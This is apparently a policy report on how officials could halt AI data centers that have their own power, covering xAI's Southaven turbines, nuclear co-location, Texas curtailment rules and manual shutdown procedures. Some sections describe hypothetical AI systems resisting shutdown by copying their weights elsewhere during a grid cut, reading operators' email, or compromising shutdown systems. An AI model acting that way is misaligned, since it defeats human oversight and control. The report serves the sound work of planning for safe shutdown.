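The NAACP has been trying to stop the Southaven turbines in court since early 2026 over air pollution. The NAACP (2026) asked for an order closing the plant until xAI had the required permits. It also wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Some of its members live less than a mile from the plant.

xAI's position is that it needed no permits. It argues that the turbines are mobile and temporary, and that it relied on what MDEQ told it in 2025. The state agrees. Under the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's order, running the temporary turbines did not violate Mississippi's rules. The order also notes that 14 of them have emission controls capable of meeting the limits for the permanent plant.

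On June 15, the US Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the lawsuit. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that the lawsuit threatens national security by seeking to cut off the power used to run Grok. It relies on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who calls Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley says Grok is one of only three advanced models suited to critical work on both Secret and Top Secret networks. He also says it helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during a military operation called Epic Fury.

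The declaration shows that the Pentagon depends on Grok, but it doesn't show that Grok needs every turbine in Southaven. xAI could probably serve the Pentagon with a fraction of its computers, and it has another campus, Colossus 1. Stanley's argument is stronger for future versions of Grok, because the declaration also says the military needs xAI to keep refining and upgrading the model.

The department also made a broader constitutional argument, that only the executive branch can decide whether to enforce the law in such a case. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) backed the motion in July, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). The EPA had said in a January rule that exempting such turbines could leave them without any emission standards.

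Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the Justice Department could join the case but could not end it alone (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30, Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules and that MDEQ's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

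The turbines kept running during the lawsuit. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) described the plant as still operating on October 20, more than six months after the lawsuit began. The NAACP had asked for an emergency order on May 6, and the court scheduled the hearing for August 24, nearly four months later. Based on the arrival dates in the order, the fleet grew from 37 turbines to 69 in the three months after the NAACP sued.

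A pollution lawsuit gives some evidence of who would object to a shutdown, but it is a poor guide to how fast a court would act against an AI system that was attacking hospitals. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, told the Justice Department that stopping the turbines would immediately disrupt the state's economy. If the Pentagon still relied on Grok, it would object even to a shutdown meant to stop Grok. Other AI companies might also object, because SpaceX rents out computing and has deals with Anthropic and Google.

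The federal government could still change sides. The U.S. Department of Justice itself points out that the EPA can issue orders or go to court against a plant that breaks the Clean Air Act, even if the state disagrees. If Brown's reading of the rules survives, the EPA would have grounds to act against the temporary turbines. It would have much weaker grounds against the permanent ones, which have a permit, so the EPA may lose this option when the last temporary turbine leaves in July 2027.

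## Data centers beside nuclear and other existing power plants

Instead of building a power plant, as xAI did in Southaven, a developer can put its data center beside an existing one. Many of these deals involve nuclear reactors, and news reports tend to call the data centers "nuclear-powered" even when no line runs from the reactor to the computers.

This section covers three arrangements. In co-location, a company takes power directly from the plant over a private line behind the meter. A company may also build next to the plant but get its power from the utility over the public grid. Or it may sign a contract for the output of a reactor hundreds of miles away, which continues to feed the grid.

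A data center that gets its power through the grid has only its own backup after a grid disconnection, even if a reactor is next door. If a direct line connects the plant to the data center, the result depends on which switch the utility opens. If the utility cuts only the data center's own grid feed, the plant can keep supplying the computers. A reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so waiting for its fuel to run out is not a practical way to shut the data center down.

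Holbrook and colleagues point out that a data center with no grid feed of its own is still connected to the grid through the plant. Cutting it off completely would mean disconnecting the plant too, and nuclear plants don't handle that well.

### Amazon and the Susquehanna plant

The best-known direct supply deal was at Susquehanna, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania whose two reactors can together produce about 2,500 MW. Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, developed a data center campus next door. In March 2024, Talen announced that it had sold the campus to Amazon for $650 million and would supply it with up to 960 MW directly from the plant.

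The plant's connection agreement with PJM already allowed 300 MW of direct supply. PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve an increase to 480 MW. The utilities Exelon and American Electric Power objected that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying its share. They estimated this could cost other customers up to $140 million a year.

On November 1, 2024, FERC rejected the increase by two votes to one because PJM had not justified departing from its standard agreement. Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, warning of harm to national security. The decision left the original 300 MW in place and didn't ban direct supply.

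In June 2025, Talen and Amazon agreed to a larger deal for up to 1,920 MW through 2042 and changed how the power would reach the campus. Talen would sell the electricity, and the local utility, PPL, would deliver it over the grid. The companies planned to switch in spring 2026, after work on the transmission lines.

Once that change is complete, the utility can disconnect Amazon's campus like any other data center, despite the reactors next door. An inspector should confirm that the old direct lines are out of service. At 300 MW, those lines could power roughly 90,000 Vera Rubin processors.

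### Federal rulings on co-location

By November 2024, companies had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 GW of co-located load, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. FERC began reviewing PJM's rules in February 2025. That December, in its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), it found the rules unlawful because their terms for co-located customers were not clear or consistent enough, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* explains.

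The order requires PJM to offer these customers new firm and non-firm grid services, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. PJM can interrupt non-firm service when the grid is short of capacity. A data center could take most of its power from the plant next door and reserve a smaller amount from the grid. An official could use the reserved amount, much like an import limit, to see how much power the site expects to need from the utility.

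FERC then turned to the rest of the country. In June 2026, it told regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centers but did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's proposal for connecting large users (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It said PJM's plan to curtail large users that don't bring new generation intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. If FERC keeps to this view, an official who wants standing authority to curtail data centers may have to get it from a state commission. In its next filing, in November, PJM proposed to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched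 large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

These rulings are about who pays for the grid and who may connect to it. Their main effect on a shutdown is indirect, because clearer rules make direct supply easier to arrange and so may make it more common.

### The other nuclear deals

Most of the large nuclear deals are contracts for power delivered through the grid.

| Plant | Buyer and seller | Size | Arrangement | Status |
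|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Amazon, Talen | Up to 1,920 MW | Next door; direct at first, then through the grid | Change planned for spring 2026 |
| Comanche Peak, Texas | Amazon, Vistra | 1,200 MW | Next door; co-location proposed | State approval pending on July 30, 2026; first power planned for 2027 |
| Crane (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1), Pennsylvania | Microsoft, Constellation | 835 MW | Contract, through the grid | Restart planned for 2027 |
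| Clinton, Illinois | Meta, Constellation | 1,121 MW | Contract, through the grid | Plant running; contract starts June 2027 |
| Perry and Davis-Besse, Ohio | Meta, Vistra | 2,176 MW, plus upgrades | Contract, through the grid | Signed January 2026; deliveries due to start December 2026 and December 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Google, NextEra | 615 MW | Contract, through the grid | Restart planned for 2029 |

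Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, said in February that the Ohio plants would operate as they do today, sending their power to the grid, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. Meta is paying to keep the reactors open and expand them, but the deal doesn't give it a power supply that would keep working if its data centers were cut off from the grid.

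World Nuclear News reports that Amazon's site at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant will reach its full 1,200 MW by 2032, about half of what the plant's two reactors can produce.

### What a reactor does when it loses the grid

A nuclear plant still needs electricity after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps giving off heat and, in most existing reactors, electric pumps have to carry that heat away. Each Susquehanna reactor produces about 4,000 MW of heat at full power. The fuel still gives off about 6 percent of that, or 240 MW, just after a shutdown, and about 0.5 percent, or 20 MW, a day later.

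The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore doesn't let a plant rely on its own turbine. The NRC's General Design Criterion 17 calls for an on-site emergency supply and two independent circuits from the grid. Its station blackout rule requires a plant to withstand the loss of both the grid and its emergency generators for a set time, often four or eight hours.

When a nuclear plant running at full power suddenly loses the grid, most of its electricity has nowhere to go. The turbine speeds up, and valves cut off its steam within a fraction of a second. But the reactor is still making steam, which has to bypass the turbine and go to the condenser, where it turns back into water. Many American plants can divert only about 25 to 40 percent of their full steam flow this way. If the reactor is making much more steam than that, it shuts down automatically.

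Nine American reactors shut down in the blackout of August 2003, including Perry, the Ohio plant now under contract to Meta. All four Spanish reactors that were running when the grid collapsed in April 2025 also shut down, and their emergency diesel generators started.

Some reactor designs can keep running when they are cut off from the grid. In 2003, four reactors in Ontario disconnected from the grid but kept running at reduced power, available to help restore the supply. French reactors can drop to "house load", the roughly 5 percent of output that the plant itself uses, although the maneuver doesn't always work. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to drop to house load from full power. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, are AP1000s.

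After a shutdown, a conventional reactor usually can't restart until the grid returns. Its main pumps need tens of megawatts, far more than its emergency generators can spare. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the nuclear reaction, also builds up in the fuel and can delay a restart for a day or more.

### Could a reactor power a data center alone?

Suppose one Susquehanna reactor is producing 1,250 MW, with 480 MW going directly to a data center and the rest to the grid. If the utility disconnects the plant from the grid, the turbine is producing 770 MW more than the data center uses. Its spinning parts store about 5,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, so the frequency starts rising by 60 × 770 ÷ (2 × 5,000) = 4.6 hertz per second. At that rate, it would be 2 hertz too high in less than half a second.

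770 MW is 62 percent of the reactor's output, and many plants cannot divert that large a share even if the valves react in time. The reactor would probably shut down, leaving the data center on its UPS and diesel generators.

A larger data center would improve the odds. At 960 MW, the surplus is 290 MW, or 23 percent of the output, which many plants could divert to the condenser. But the reactor would then have to match changes in the data center's demand. If a pause in training cuts the load to a quarter, 720 MW of demand disappears within seconds and returns just as fast. A reactor built to follow demand can change its output by about 5 percent a minute, or 62.5 MW, so it would need almost 12 minutes to match either change.

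Batteries could fill the gap, but they would have to deliver 720 MW at first and less as the reactor caught up, about 70 MWh in total. That is a tenth of the energy of the batteries planned for Meta's Bowling Green site, but more than twice their power. An owner could also keep the reactor at steady output and divert steam when the computers paused. The engineering is difficult but not obviously impossible, especially with a reactor design that can drop to house load.

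American operating licenses impose a firmer limit. Under the NRC's standard technical specifications, if a plant loses both grid circuits, its operator has 24 hours to restore one. If the operator can't, it must shut down the reactor within another 6 to 12 hours, depending on the reactor type. The NRC can temporarily decline to enforce such a limit, but a government trying to stop the data center would have little reason to allow that.

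A conventional American reactor is therefore unlikely to power an AI cluster for more than a few seconds once both are cut off from the grid, and its license would normally require it to shut down within a day and a half. An official still shouldn't disconnect a whole nuclear plant to stop the data center beside it. The grid could lose 2,500 MW, and the reactors would depend on emergency generators for cooling, while the data center might keep running on its own diesel generators. It is much safer to disconnect the line between the plant and the data center and leave the reactors connected to the grid.

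### Small reactors

Small reactors could be better suited to powering a data center on their own. NuScale, an American company, has designed a 77 MW reactor that sits in a pool of water and can cool itself after a shutdown without electric pumps. The NRC approved the design in May 2025. NuScale says a plant with several of these reactors can run and restart without the grid. In a twelve-reactor plant, the failure of one would remove only about 8 percent of the 924 MW capacity.

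TerraPower's Natrium design handles changes in demand by storing heat. Its 345 MW reactor heats molten salt, which the plant stores in tanks and uses to make steam. The turbine can produce up to 500 MW for more than five hours and reduce its output when demand is low, while the reactor runs steadily. The salt would help with changes over minutes and hours, but the plant would still need batteries for swings that last a second.

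These features come from designs, and nobody has tested them with a large AI cluster. Developers still have much to prove. In Virginia, Oklo, another reactor developer, wanted to connect a 750 MW plant combining several technologies. PJM dropped it from the current round of studies, reportedly because Oklo had not shown that the plant could stay connected through a sudden voltage drop (Howland (2026), in *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle*). FERC rejected Oklo's complaint in September (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*). Oklo had warned that missing the round would delay the project by at least 18 months.

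That dispute was about what Oklo had demonstrated in its application, so it isn't evidence that the plant would fail. But island operation is harder than riding out a brief voltage drop, and a developer's plant would have to do both.

The first commercial small reactors of these types are due around 2030, so they don't affect today's clusters. If they work as planned, the authorities could not stop them by turning back fuel trucks or closing a pipeline, as they could with diesel and gas plants. A single 77 MW unit could power a slowed cluster for well over a year without refueling. To halt the site, someone would have to shut down the reactor or disconnect it from the computers.

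### The Freestone gas plant and the 30-minute rule

Texas has gone furthest in regulating data centers that take power from existing plants. Senate Bill 6, which also lets the grid operator order large customers onto their backup generators, has a separate co-location rule for customers of 75 MW or more that want to share a connection with a plant that was on the grid by September 1, 2025. Lawmakers worried that such customers would take existing power away from everyone else.

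The law's term for this is net metering, because the meter at the shared connection records only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center uses. ERCOT studies each proposal, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas can approve it, reject it or attach conditions.

In May 2026, the commission approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County and a 760 MW data center next door, according to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026). Calpine, part of Constellation, owns the plant, and CyrusOne is developing the data center. Power Magazine's *Constellation, CyrusOne Announce Deal for Texas Data Center* described a 380 MW agreement in February, half the approved load. CyrusOne broke ground in June and plans to finish three buildings in 2027, according to Baxtel's directory entry *CyrusOne*.

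The approval has a condition that applies when the grid is short of power. ERCOT first warns the plant and the data center to get ready. If ERCOT then orders them to return the plant's full output to the grid, they have 30 minutes to do so. The data center can comply by reducing its load or switching to backup generation. ERCOT later tells them when they can resume normal operation.

This instruction is unusually useful to an official because it cuts off a supply that an ordinary grid disconnection could miss. It takes the data center off the neighboring plant within half an hour, through a procedure both companies must prepare for. But like the law's rule on backup generators, it doesn't require the computers to stop. If CyrusOne installs enough diesel generators, they could supply all 760 MW. They would burn about 1.3 million gallons of diesel a day, or some 150 tanker loads.

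CyrusOne could instead install little backup and plan to turn the computers off. An official who read its plan for complying with the condition would therefore learn a lot about whether the campus could keep running until an order ended.

The gas plant is a better candidate for island operation than a reactor because it has no nuclear fuel to keep cool and gas turbines can reduce their output much faster. If the utility disconnected the plant and the data center together at full load, the plant would be producing 339 MW more than the data center needed, or 31 percent of the plant's output. Whether the plant would reduce its output or shut down depends on its controls, which an official would need to check.

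### How strict is the Texas rule?

A case in Armstrong County tested how much of a data center the rule covers. In April 2026, the commission approved a 265 MW data center beside a 265.5 MW wind farm. Crusoe and the wind farm's owner had applied in January to add a second data center of 260 MW, which Crusoe is developing with Google. They argued that the wind farm could return no more than 265.5 MW to the grid, so requiring both data centers to shut down would count the same power twice.

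The commission disagreed in July. It reasoned that if only the first data center stopped, the second would use the wind power and none would reach the grid. ERCOT had also warned that companies could pair a huge data center with a tiny power plant to protect most of their load from cuts. According to Utility Dive, the second data center must now be able to disconnect completely within 30 minutes, using physical breakers if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when it can.

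Crusoe also argued that such shutdowns could damage hardware and lose data. The commission treated this as a business risk the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. For an AI training run, half an hour should be ample time to save a checkpoint, so little work might be lost. Damage to equipment from repeated shutdowns is a more serious concern.

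Strict conditions may encourage owners to make their sites harder to stop. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that this kind of site "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to power the load off the grid for a meaningful time, and he called this an untested assumption. White & Case also suggests that the rule could encourage long-lasting batteries and sites that can run entirely on their own.

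White & Case note that 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines are under construction at the Armstrong County site for other parts of the project. An official should find out whether those turbines could also power the two data centers beside the wind farm. If they could, the operator might be able to comply with an order to disconnect from the grid without turning off any computers.

Amazon's application at Comanche Peak will show whether Texas applies the same conditions to nuclear power. The 30-minute rule would suit a reactor because the plant could stay connected and send the data center's share to the grid without changing its output. Amazon would then have to shut down up to 1,200 MW of load or run it on backup power. Running all of it on diesel would take about 2 million gallons a day.

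## Stopping the on-site supply as well

The authorities need help from several parties besides the utility to halt a data center that has its own power. The company running the AI system has to stop it, site staff have to shut down the generators and batteries, and suppliers have to stop delivering fuel. Even if everyone cooperates, this can take hours at an unprepared site.

### The 2021 fire in Strasbourg

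In March 2021, a data center in Strasbourg, France, caught fire, and firefighters needed the power off before they could safely use much water. The site belonged to OVH, a French cloud company, and had two grid connections, diesel generators and rooms full of lead batteries. The times in the table come from BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official investigation by a French government office that studies industrial accidents.

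| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm |
| About 00:58 | Firefighters ask for the power to be off |
| 01:13 | OVH staff shut off the backup supply in the burning building |
| 01:28 | OVH staff shut off the backup supply in the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | The utility disconnects the site remotely, from a substation upstream |
| 02:14 | The burning building still has current |
| 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |
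| 03:28 | The site has no current, by BEA-RI's account of the firefighting |

The grid disconnection came 52 minutes after the request. It took at least another 40 minutes to make the site safe.

BEA-RI found several reasons for the delay. The site had no main switch that people could easily reach in a fire. The utility said its crew couldn't work in the substation next to the burning building because OVH owned it, and by the time the crew arrived, the fire had made work there impossible anyway. The generators would have started automatically when grid power failed, so OVH's staff had to disable them first. The batteries then lasted roughly 20 minutes more, but nobody at the scene had a precise figure.

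An AI campus that isn't on fire would be easier to work in than the Strasbourg site was, but it could also be far larger. The order of events in Strasbourg still makes sense there. Staff disabled the generators before the utility cut the grid connection, so the loss of grid power didn't start them.

### Who has to act

The table lists what has to happen besides the grid disconnection. The times are rough estimates, counted from when somebody reaches the right person.

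| Step | Who has to cooperate | Likely time | If they refuse or nobody can reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI system and block a restart | The company running it | Under a minute to an hour | The building's owner can switch off the racks |
| Shut down generators, gas plant and UPS | The building's owner and staff, and any contractor running the plant | About an hour with a tested procedure, several hours without | Officials need a court order or a legal power to send in their own engineers |
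| Suspend gas delivery | The pipeline company or gas utility | Minutes to hours, plus the gas left in the pipe | A regulator or court may be able to order it; the plant runs in the meantime |
| Stop deliveries of diesel and trucked gas | Every distributor that might serve the site | Hours, with no effect until stored fuel runs out | Officials have to turn trucks back at the gate, if the law allows it |
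| Confirm the halt | Inspectors, with staff to guide them | Hours, then for as long as the halt lasts | Officials leave the other cuts in place and assume the site is running |

Canceling a training job may not stop it for long. Training software commonly restarts from the latest checkpoint after a failure, so the operator also has to turn off automatic restarts and disable the accounts that could resubmit the job. Switching off the racks by hand is a useful second safeguard because it doesn't depend on software that the AI system may have altered.

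At a rented site, the people who can switch off the generators usually don't work for the AI company. At OpenAI's Frontier campus in Texas, for example, Vantage is building the data center and VoltaGrid holds the permit for the gas engines. An official who had only OpenAI's phone number could take an hour to find the right people at Vantage or VoltaGrid.

Gas companies have some practice at cutting off large customers. In Britain, a customer must by law stop using gas as soon as its network company tells it to in a supply emergency, and the company makes first contact by telephone, according to SGN's *Gas supply emergencies*. About 60 power stations and industrial sites connect directly to the national transmission system. *NEC Assurance Exercise Participation Requirements* (2025) describes how National Gas, which runs the system, rehearses contacting them and asking them to stop. But the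 procedure is meant for gas shortages and relies on customers to turn off their own equipment. If a data center operator refused, the supplier would have to close a valve, and it would want a clear legal order first.

Diesel is harder to cut off because many companies sell it. If one distributor stopped delivering, the operator could call another, perhaps in the next state. Stopping fuel trucks at the data center's gate would probably work better than calling every distributor, but officials would have to guard the gate around the clock until the fuel on site ran out.

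### Emergency power-off buttons

Many data centers have an emergency power-off (EPO) button that quickly cuts power to equipment. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* describes a version that shuts off everything from one place, including UPS units, batteries and generators. If every AI site had such a button, shutting them all down could take seconds.

US electrical rules require much less. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018), the National Electrical Code requires a way to disconnect the electronic equipment and dedicated cooling in a computer room, or in one zone of it. This rule applies only if the owner uses the looser wiring methods that the code allows in such rooms. TIA-942, a widely used data center standard, requires an EPO only where the local authority does, according to EPI, a company that publishes its own standard for running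 data centers. A large campus could therefore have dozens of EPO buttons or none.

Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* explains that the code's rule is meant to protect firefighters from electrocution. A firefighter only needs the power off in one room, but an official trying to stop an AI system also has to consider whether generators outside are still running or another hall has taken over the work.

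Equipment with its own battery may also keep running after the button is pressed. IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* describes an older computer that keeps running on its internal battery after the room's power goes off, unless a cable connects it to the room's EPO. The AI racks with built-in batteries that Song and colleagues describe might also keep running, though their batteries would probably last seconds rather than hours.

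The code exempts some critical sites from having a button. According to EC&M, the conditions include an approved procedure for removing power and qualified staff who are always available to guide emergency responders. A site that qualifies should therefore have a written shutdown plan and somebody on duty who knows it. An official should ask for that plan whether or not the site has buttons.

### Which cut should come first?

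If the operator is trustworthy and reachable, it should shut down the AI system first, with the power cuts ready in case that fails. The operator can stop one job in under a minute, save any evidence and avoid disrupting anyone else in the building. Then site staff can shut down the backup supply, and the utility can disconnect the site to make a restart harder.

Cutting the grid first can waste time, because the computers keep running on backup power. Staff who might have been switching off racks may instead be responding to alarms and starting generators, as they are trained to do in an outage. The authorities will have used their most visible measure and will still need the same cooperation as before.

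An AI system that can read the site's power monitoring would also learn of a grid cut almost immediately, and could use the time left on backup power to copy itself elsewhere. If its weights took up 2 terabytes, sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than three minutes, so even the five-minute batteries common in new data centers would last long enough. The operator should therefore disconnect the affected machines from the network before anyone cuts the power, or at the same moment.

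If officials ask the operator first, the operator may stall, or the AI system may be reading the operator's email. Colgan and colleagues point out that an agent could also compromise the computer systems that would carry out a shutdown order. Officials can reduce these risks by contacting the building's owner in person or by telephone and asking for racks to be switched off by hand.

The grid and fuel cuts should come first when the operator is hostile, or when officials have good reason to think an AI system controls the operator's communications. Both supplies should then stop at the same time, so that neither can replace the other. Gas left in the pipe may run the plant for a while, so the supplier may need to act somewhat earlier than the utility. A site without backup, like the AI halls at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, is another exception, because the grid cut alone may be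 the fastest way to stop the chips there.

In an uncertain case, officials could give the operator a short deadline, say 15 minutes, to prove that the system was off. The utility and gas supplier would prepare the cuts during that time, which the utility would also need to warn the grid operator about the lost load. If the deadline passed without proof, the cuts would follow without further discussion.

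### A 300 MW example

A hypothetical site shows how much these choices matter. Its full load is 300 MW, including cooling. A 200 MW gas plant runs all the time and can run without the grid, which supplies the other 100 MW. The site has batteries that can carry the full load for two hours (600 MWh) and diesel generators with enough fuel to carry it for 48 hours (14,400 MWh, or about 1 million gallons). In the reduced-load case, the operator turns off most of the racks and runs the rest of the site on 30 MW.

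| Action | Full load, 300 MW | Reduced load, 30 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cut alone | No halt: about 6 days at full load, then 200 MW while gas arrives | No halt while gas arrives |
| Grid and gas cuts, with 20 tanker loads of diesel a day | No halt: about 3 days at full load, then about 100 MW | No halt |
| Grid and gas cuts, no fuel deliveries | 50 hours | 500 hours, or about 3 weeks |
| Full staff cooperation | About an hour | About an hour |

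If only the grid is cut, the batteries and diesel just have to supply the missing 100 MW. Together they hold 15,000 MWh, enough for 150 hours. After that, the operator has to switch off a third of the load, but the gas plant can power the rest for months.

Cutting the gas as well leaves the whole site with 15,000 MWh, enough for 50 hours at 300 MW or 500 hours at 30 MW. These are ideal figures. Running many engines at low output would waste fuel and shorten the 500 hours. Gas left in a pipe like the earlier ten-mile example would add about two hours at 300 MW or 20 hours at 30 MW.

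At 30 MW, the site burns about 50,000 gallons of diesel a day, so six tanker loads a day would keep it running indefinitely. Stopping the trucks therefore matters a great deal against an operator that has slowed its cluster, but it makes little difference in the first two days.

The estimate for staff cooperation assumes that computers account for 250 MW of the load, which would mean 100 power pods in the design that Challa and colleagues describe. If ten people each needed five minutes per pod, they would finish in 50 minutes, while the gas plant's crew shut down its engines. Reducing the load would hardly change that time, because staff would still have to visit the idle pods so that nobody could restart the work there. If they stopped the generators and the gas plant but forgot the batteries, the computers could run for another two hours at full load or 20 hours at reduced load.

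Staff cooperation would stop the site about 50 times faster than cutting off its grid power and gas if it were running at full load, and about 500 times faster at reduced load. Even reluctant cooperation is worth pursuing. If officials needed a day to get a court order and staff then obeyed it, the site would halt after about 25 hours, half the time its fuel would last at full load. The authorities could cut off the grid and gas while they waited for the order, unless the harm from warning the site outweighed the benefit of the head start.

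### Signs that a site is still running

After the cuts, officials can look for signs of power from outside the fence, though each one can mislead them.

A thermal camera can detect hot exhaust, but an engine that stopped recently is still warm, so two images taken a few hours apart are better than one. Batteries produce no exhaust. Heat from the cooling system is a more general sign that the computers are running, because nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat. A site whose computers use 30 MW has to remove about 30 MW of heat.

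Fuel trucks arriving at the site are strong evidence that the operator intends to keep the data center running. Their absence is only weak evidence of a shutdown at first, because the example site could run at 30 MW for 20 days on the diesel in its tanks.

Internet carriers can tell whether data still flows to and from the site, even if they can't read it. Traffic shows that something there has power, but it could be a router or another tenant's server. A lack of traffic doesn't prove that the chips have stopped, because they can keep computing with the network unplugged.

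A site that has lost power can also restart automatically. Owners often set servers to switch on when power returns, and some gas engines can start by themselves in under ten seconds. If staff shut down one source without disabling the others, the servers may be running again after a minute.

The surest check is for an inspector to walk through the halls with a site electrician and confirm that no source is powering the AI racks. Cameras can then watch the racks and switches. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs for checking what a data center is doing. These suit a halt well because an operator could hardly restart a large cluster without its own technicians knowing. Inspectors should not rush to confirm that the power is off. In Strasbourg, firefighters and OVH's staff were at the scene, yet BEA-RI gives two times, almost an hour apart, for when the site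 became safe.

Someone also has to decide when to restore power. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing the measures before removing the threat could allow the AI system to resume. The framework suggests that data centers first restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* proposes a shutdown power that would require the operator to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work.

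### Harm to other services and to equipment

Cutting all the power also stops services unrelated to the AI system. On October 15, 2022, a fire started at a data center in Pangyo, South Korea, that housed much of the equipment for KakaoTalk, a messaging service that 90 percent of South Koreans use. Many finance and travel apps rely on Kakao accounts and failed too, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Police raid SK Group over Kakao fire outage*, and the disruption lasted for much of the following week.

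The fire began at about 3:19 p.m., and service power went off about three minutes later, according to Lim in *Ministry of Science and ICT "Prompt Support for Recovery from Fire Incident*. SK C&C, which operates the building, says it spoke to Kakao at 4:40 about cutting the power so that firefighters could use water. Kakao received notice of the cut at 4:53 and began moving traffic to a second data center nine minutes later. Lee reports in *SK C&C "Reported Fire to Kakao Within 4 Minutes"...Tense Standoff* that the companies later disagreed about when Kakao first heard of the fire, with SK C&C saying 3:33 and Kakao saying 4:03.

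The fire caused much of this harm, so a planned shutdown should do less harm. But the dispute shows that an operator and its customers can easily lose half an hour at the start of an emergency. In an AI shutdown, warning every tenant might also warn the AI system, or a customer who was misusing it. Officials would have to decide in advance which tenants needed notice.

Restarting can take much longer than stopping. After an explosion in an electrical room at a Houston data center in 2008, the fire department told the hosting company, The Planet, to shut down all its generators. About 9,000 servers lost power. The blast damaged none of them, but after about two days the company had restored power to only 6,000, according to The Register's *Fire at The Planet takes down thousands of websites* (2008). Staff then brought one group of servers back in batches and expected that some might need to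 be inspected for physical problems, according to Data Center Knowledge's *The Planet power is back migrations continue* (2008). Much of the delay came from the damage to the electrical room, which a planned shutdown would not cause.

A sudden cut also erases whatever is in the computers' working memory. A training run would lose only the work since its last checkpoint, but investigators could lose the record of what the AI system was doing when it stopped. If a delay of a few minutes is acceptable, staff should save that record on a disconnected machine before turning off the power.

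The safest order for the equipment is to stop the chips, leave the cooling on for a few minutes, and then switch off the racks. During a long halt, some power should stay on for lighting, fire detection and the pumps that keep water from freezing in the pipes. Leaving these systems on doesn't prevent a halt as long as none of the power can reach the AI chips.

### What to arrange in advance

A tested manual shutdown is probably the most valuable preparation, because it turns a job of unknown length into one that takes about an hour. It needs a written plan, clear labels and enough trained people on every shift. BEA-RI concluded that a data center should be able to disconnect itself from the grid without waiting for an outside company, and that it needs a simple way to keep its generators from starting. By July 2022, OVH had rewritten its electrical documents to make them easier for firefighters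 to follow. OVH (2022) told the investigators that the fire services had also visited all its sites within four months of the fire.

Drills test whether the plan works. At Strasbourg, the fire service had no plan on file for the site, and BEA-RI recommended regular exercises. South Korea's science ministry made safety drills mandatory for data centers after the Pangyo fire. A drill for an AI shutdown should include the gas supplier and the utility, and measure the time from the first telephone call to a confirmed halt. Staff can practice on one hall at a time during maintenance, without stopping the whole site.

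Separate circuits for AI and critical services would make officials more willing to order a power cut. If a hospital's records and a dangerous AI agent share a power pod, nobody can cut power to one without cutting it to the other. OVH said in 2022 that it was installing separate cut-off controls for each zone of its data centers, so that customers in other zones could keep their service. Separate circuits are cheap to include in a new building but expensive to add to an old one, and they fail if the operator can quietly move the AI work to the protected circuits. The plan should limit how many AI chips those circuits can power.

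With a register of on-site power, officials would know whom to call and how long they have. It should list each source, its fuel supplier, the halls it feeds and a phone number that someone answers at night. Registers go out of date quickly. OVH declared 12.5 MW of generators in 2016, then added buildings and generators without updating the declaration before the fire. xAI's turbine fleet in Southaven more than doubled in under four months. Owners should have to report a new generator before starting it, and inspectors should check a sample of entries each year.

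Agreements with fuel suppliers are the least useful of these measures, but they cost little. A contract clause could let the gas company and the main diesel distributor suspend deliveries when lawfully ordered to, without owing the customer compensation. That would remove one reason for them to hesitate. The clause wouldn't bind a distributor the operator had never used before, or affect fuel already in the tanks.

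### Operators' objections

Data center operators have disliked emergency power-off (EPO) controls for decades, with good reason. People have mistaken EPO buttons for door releases, according to IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017), and accidental use was once a major cause of outages. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on backup power doesn't want one person to be able to shut it all off by accident.

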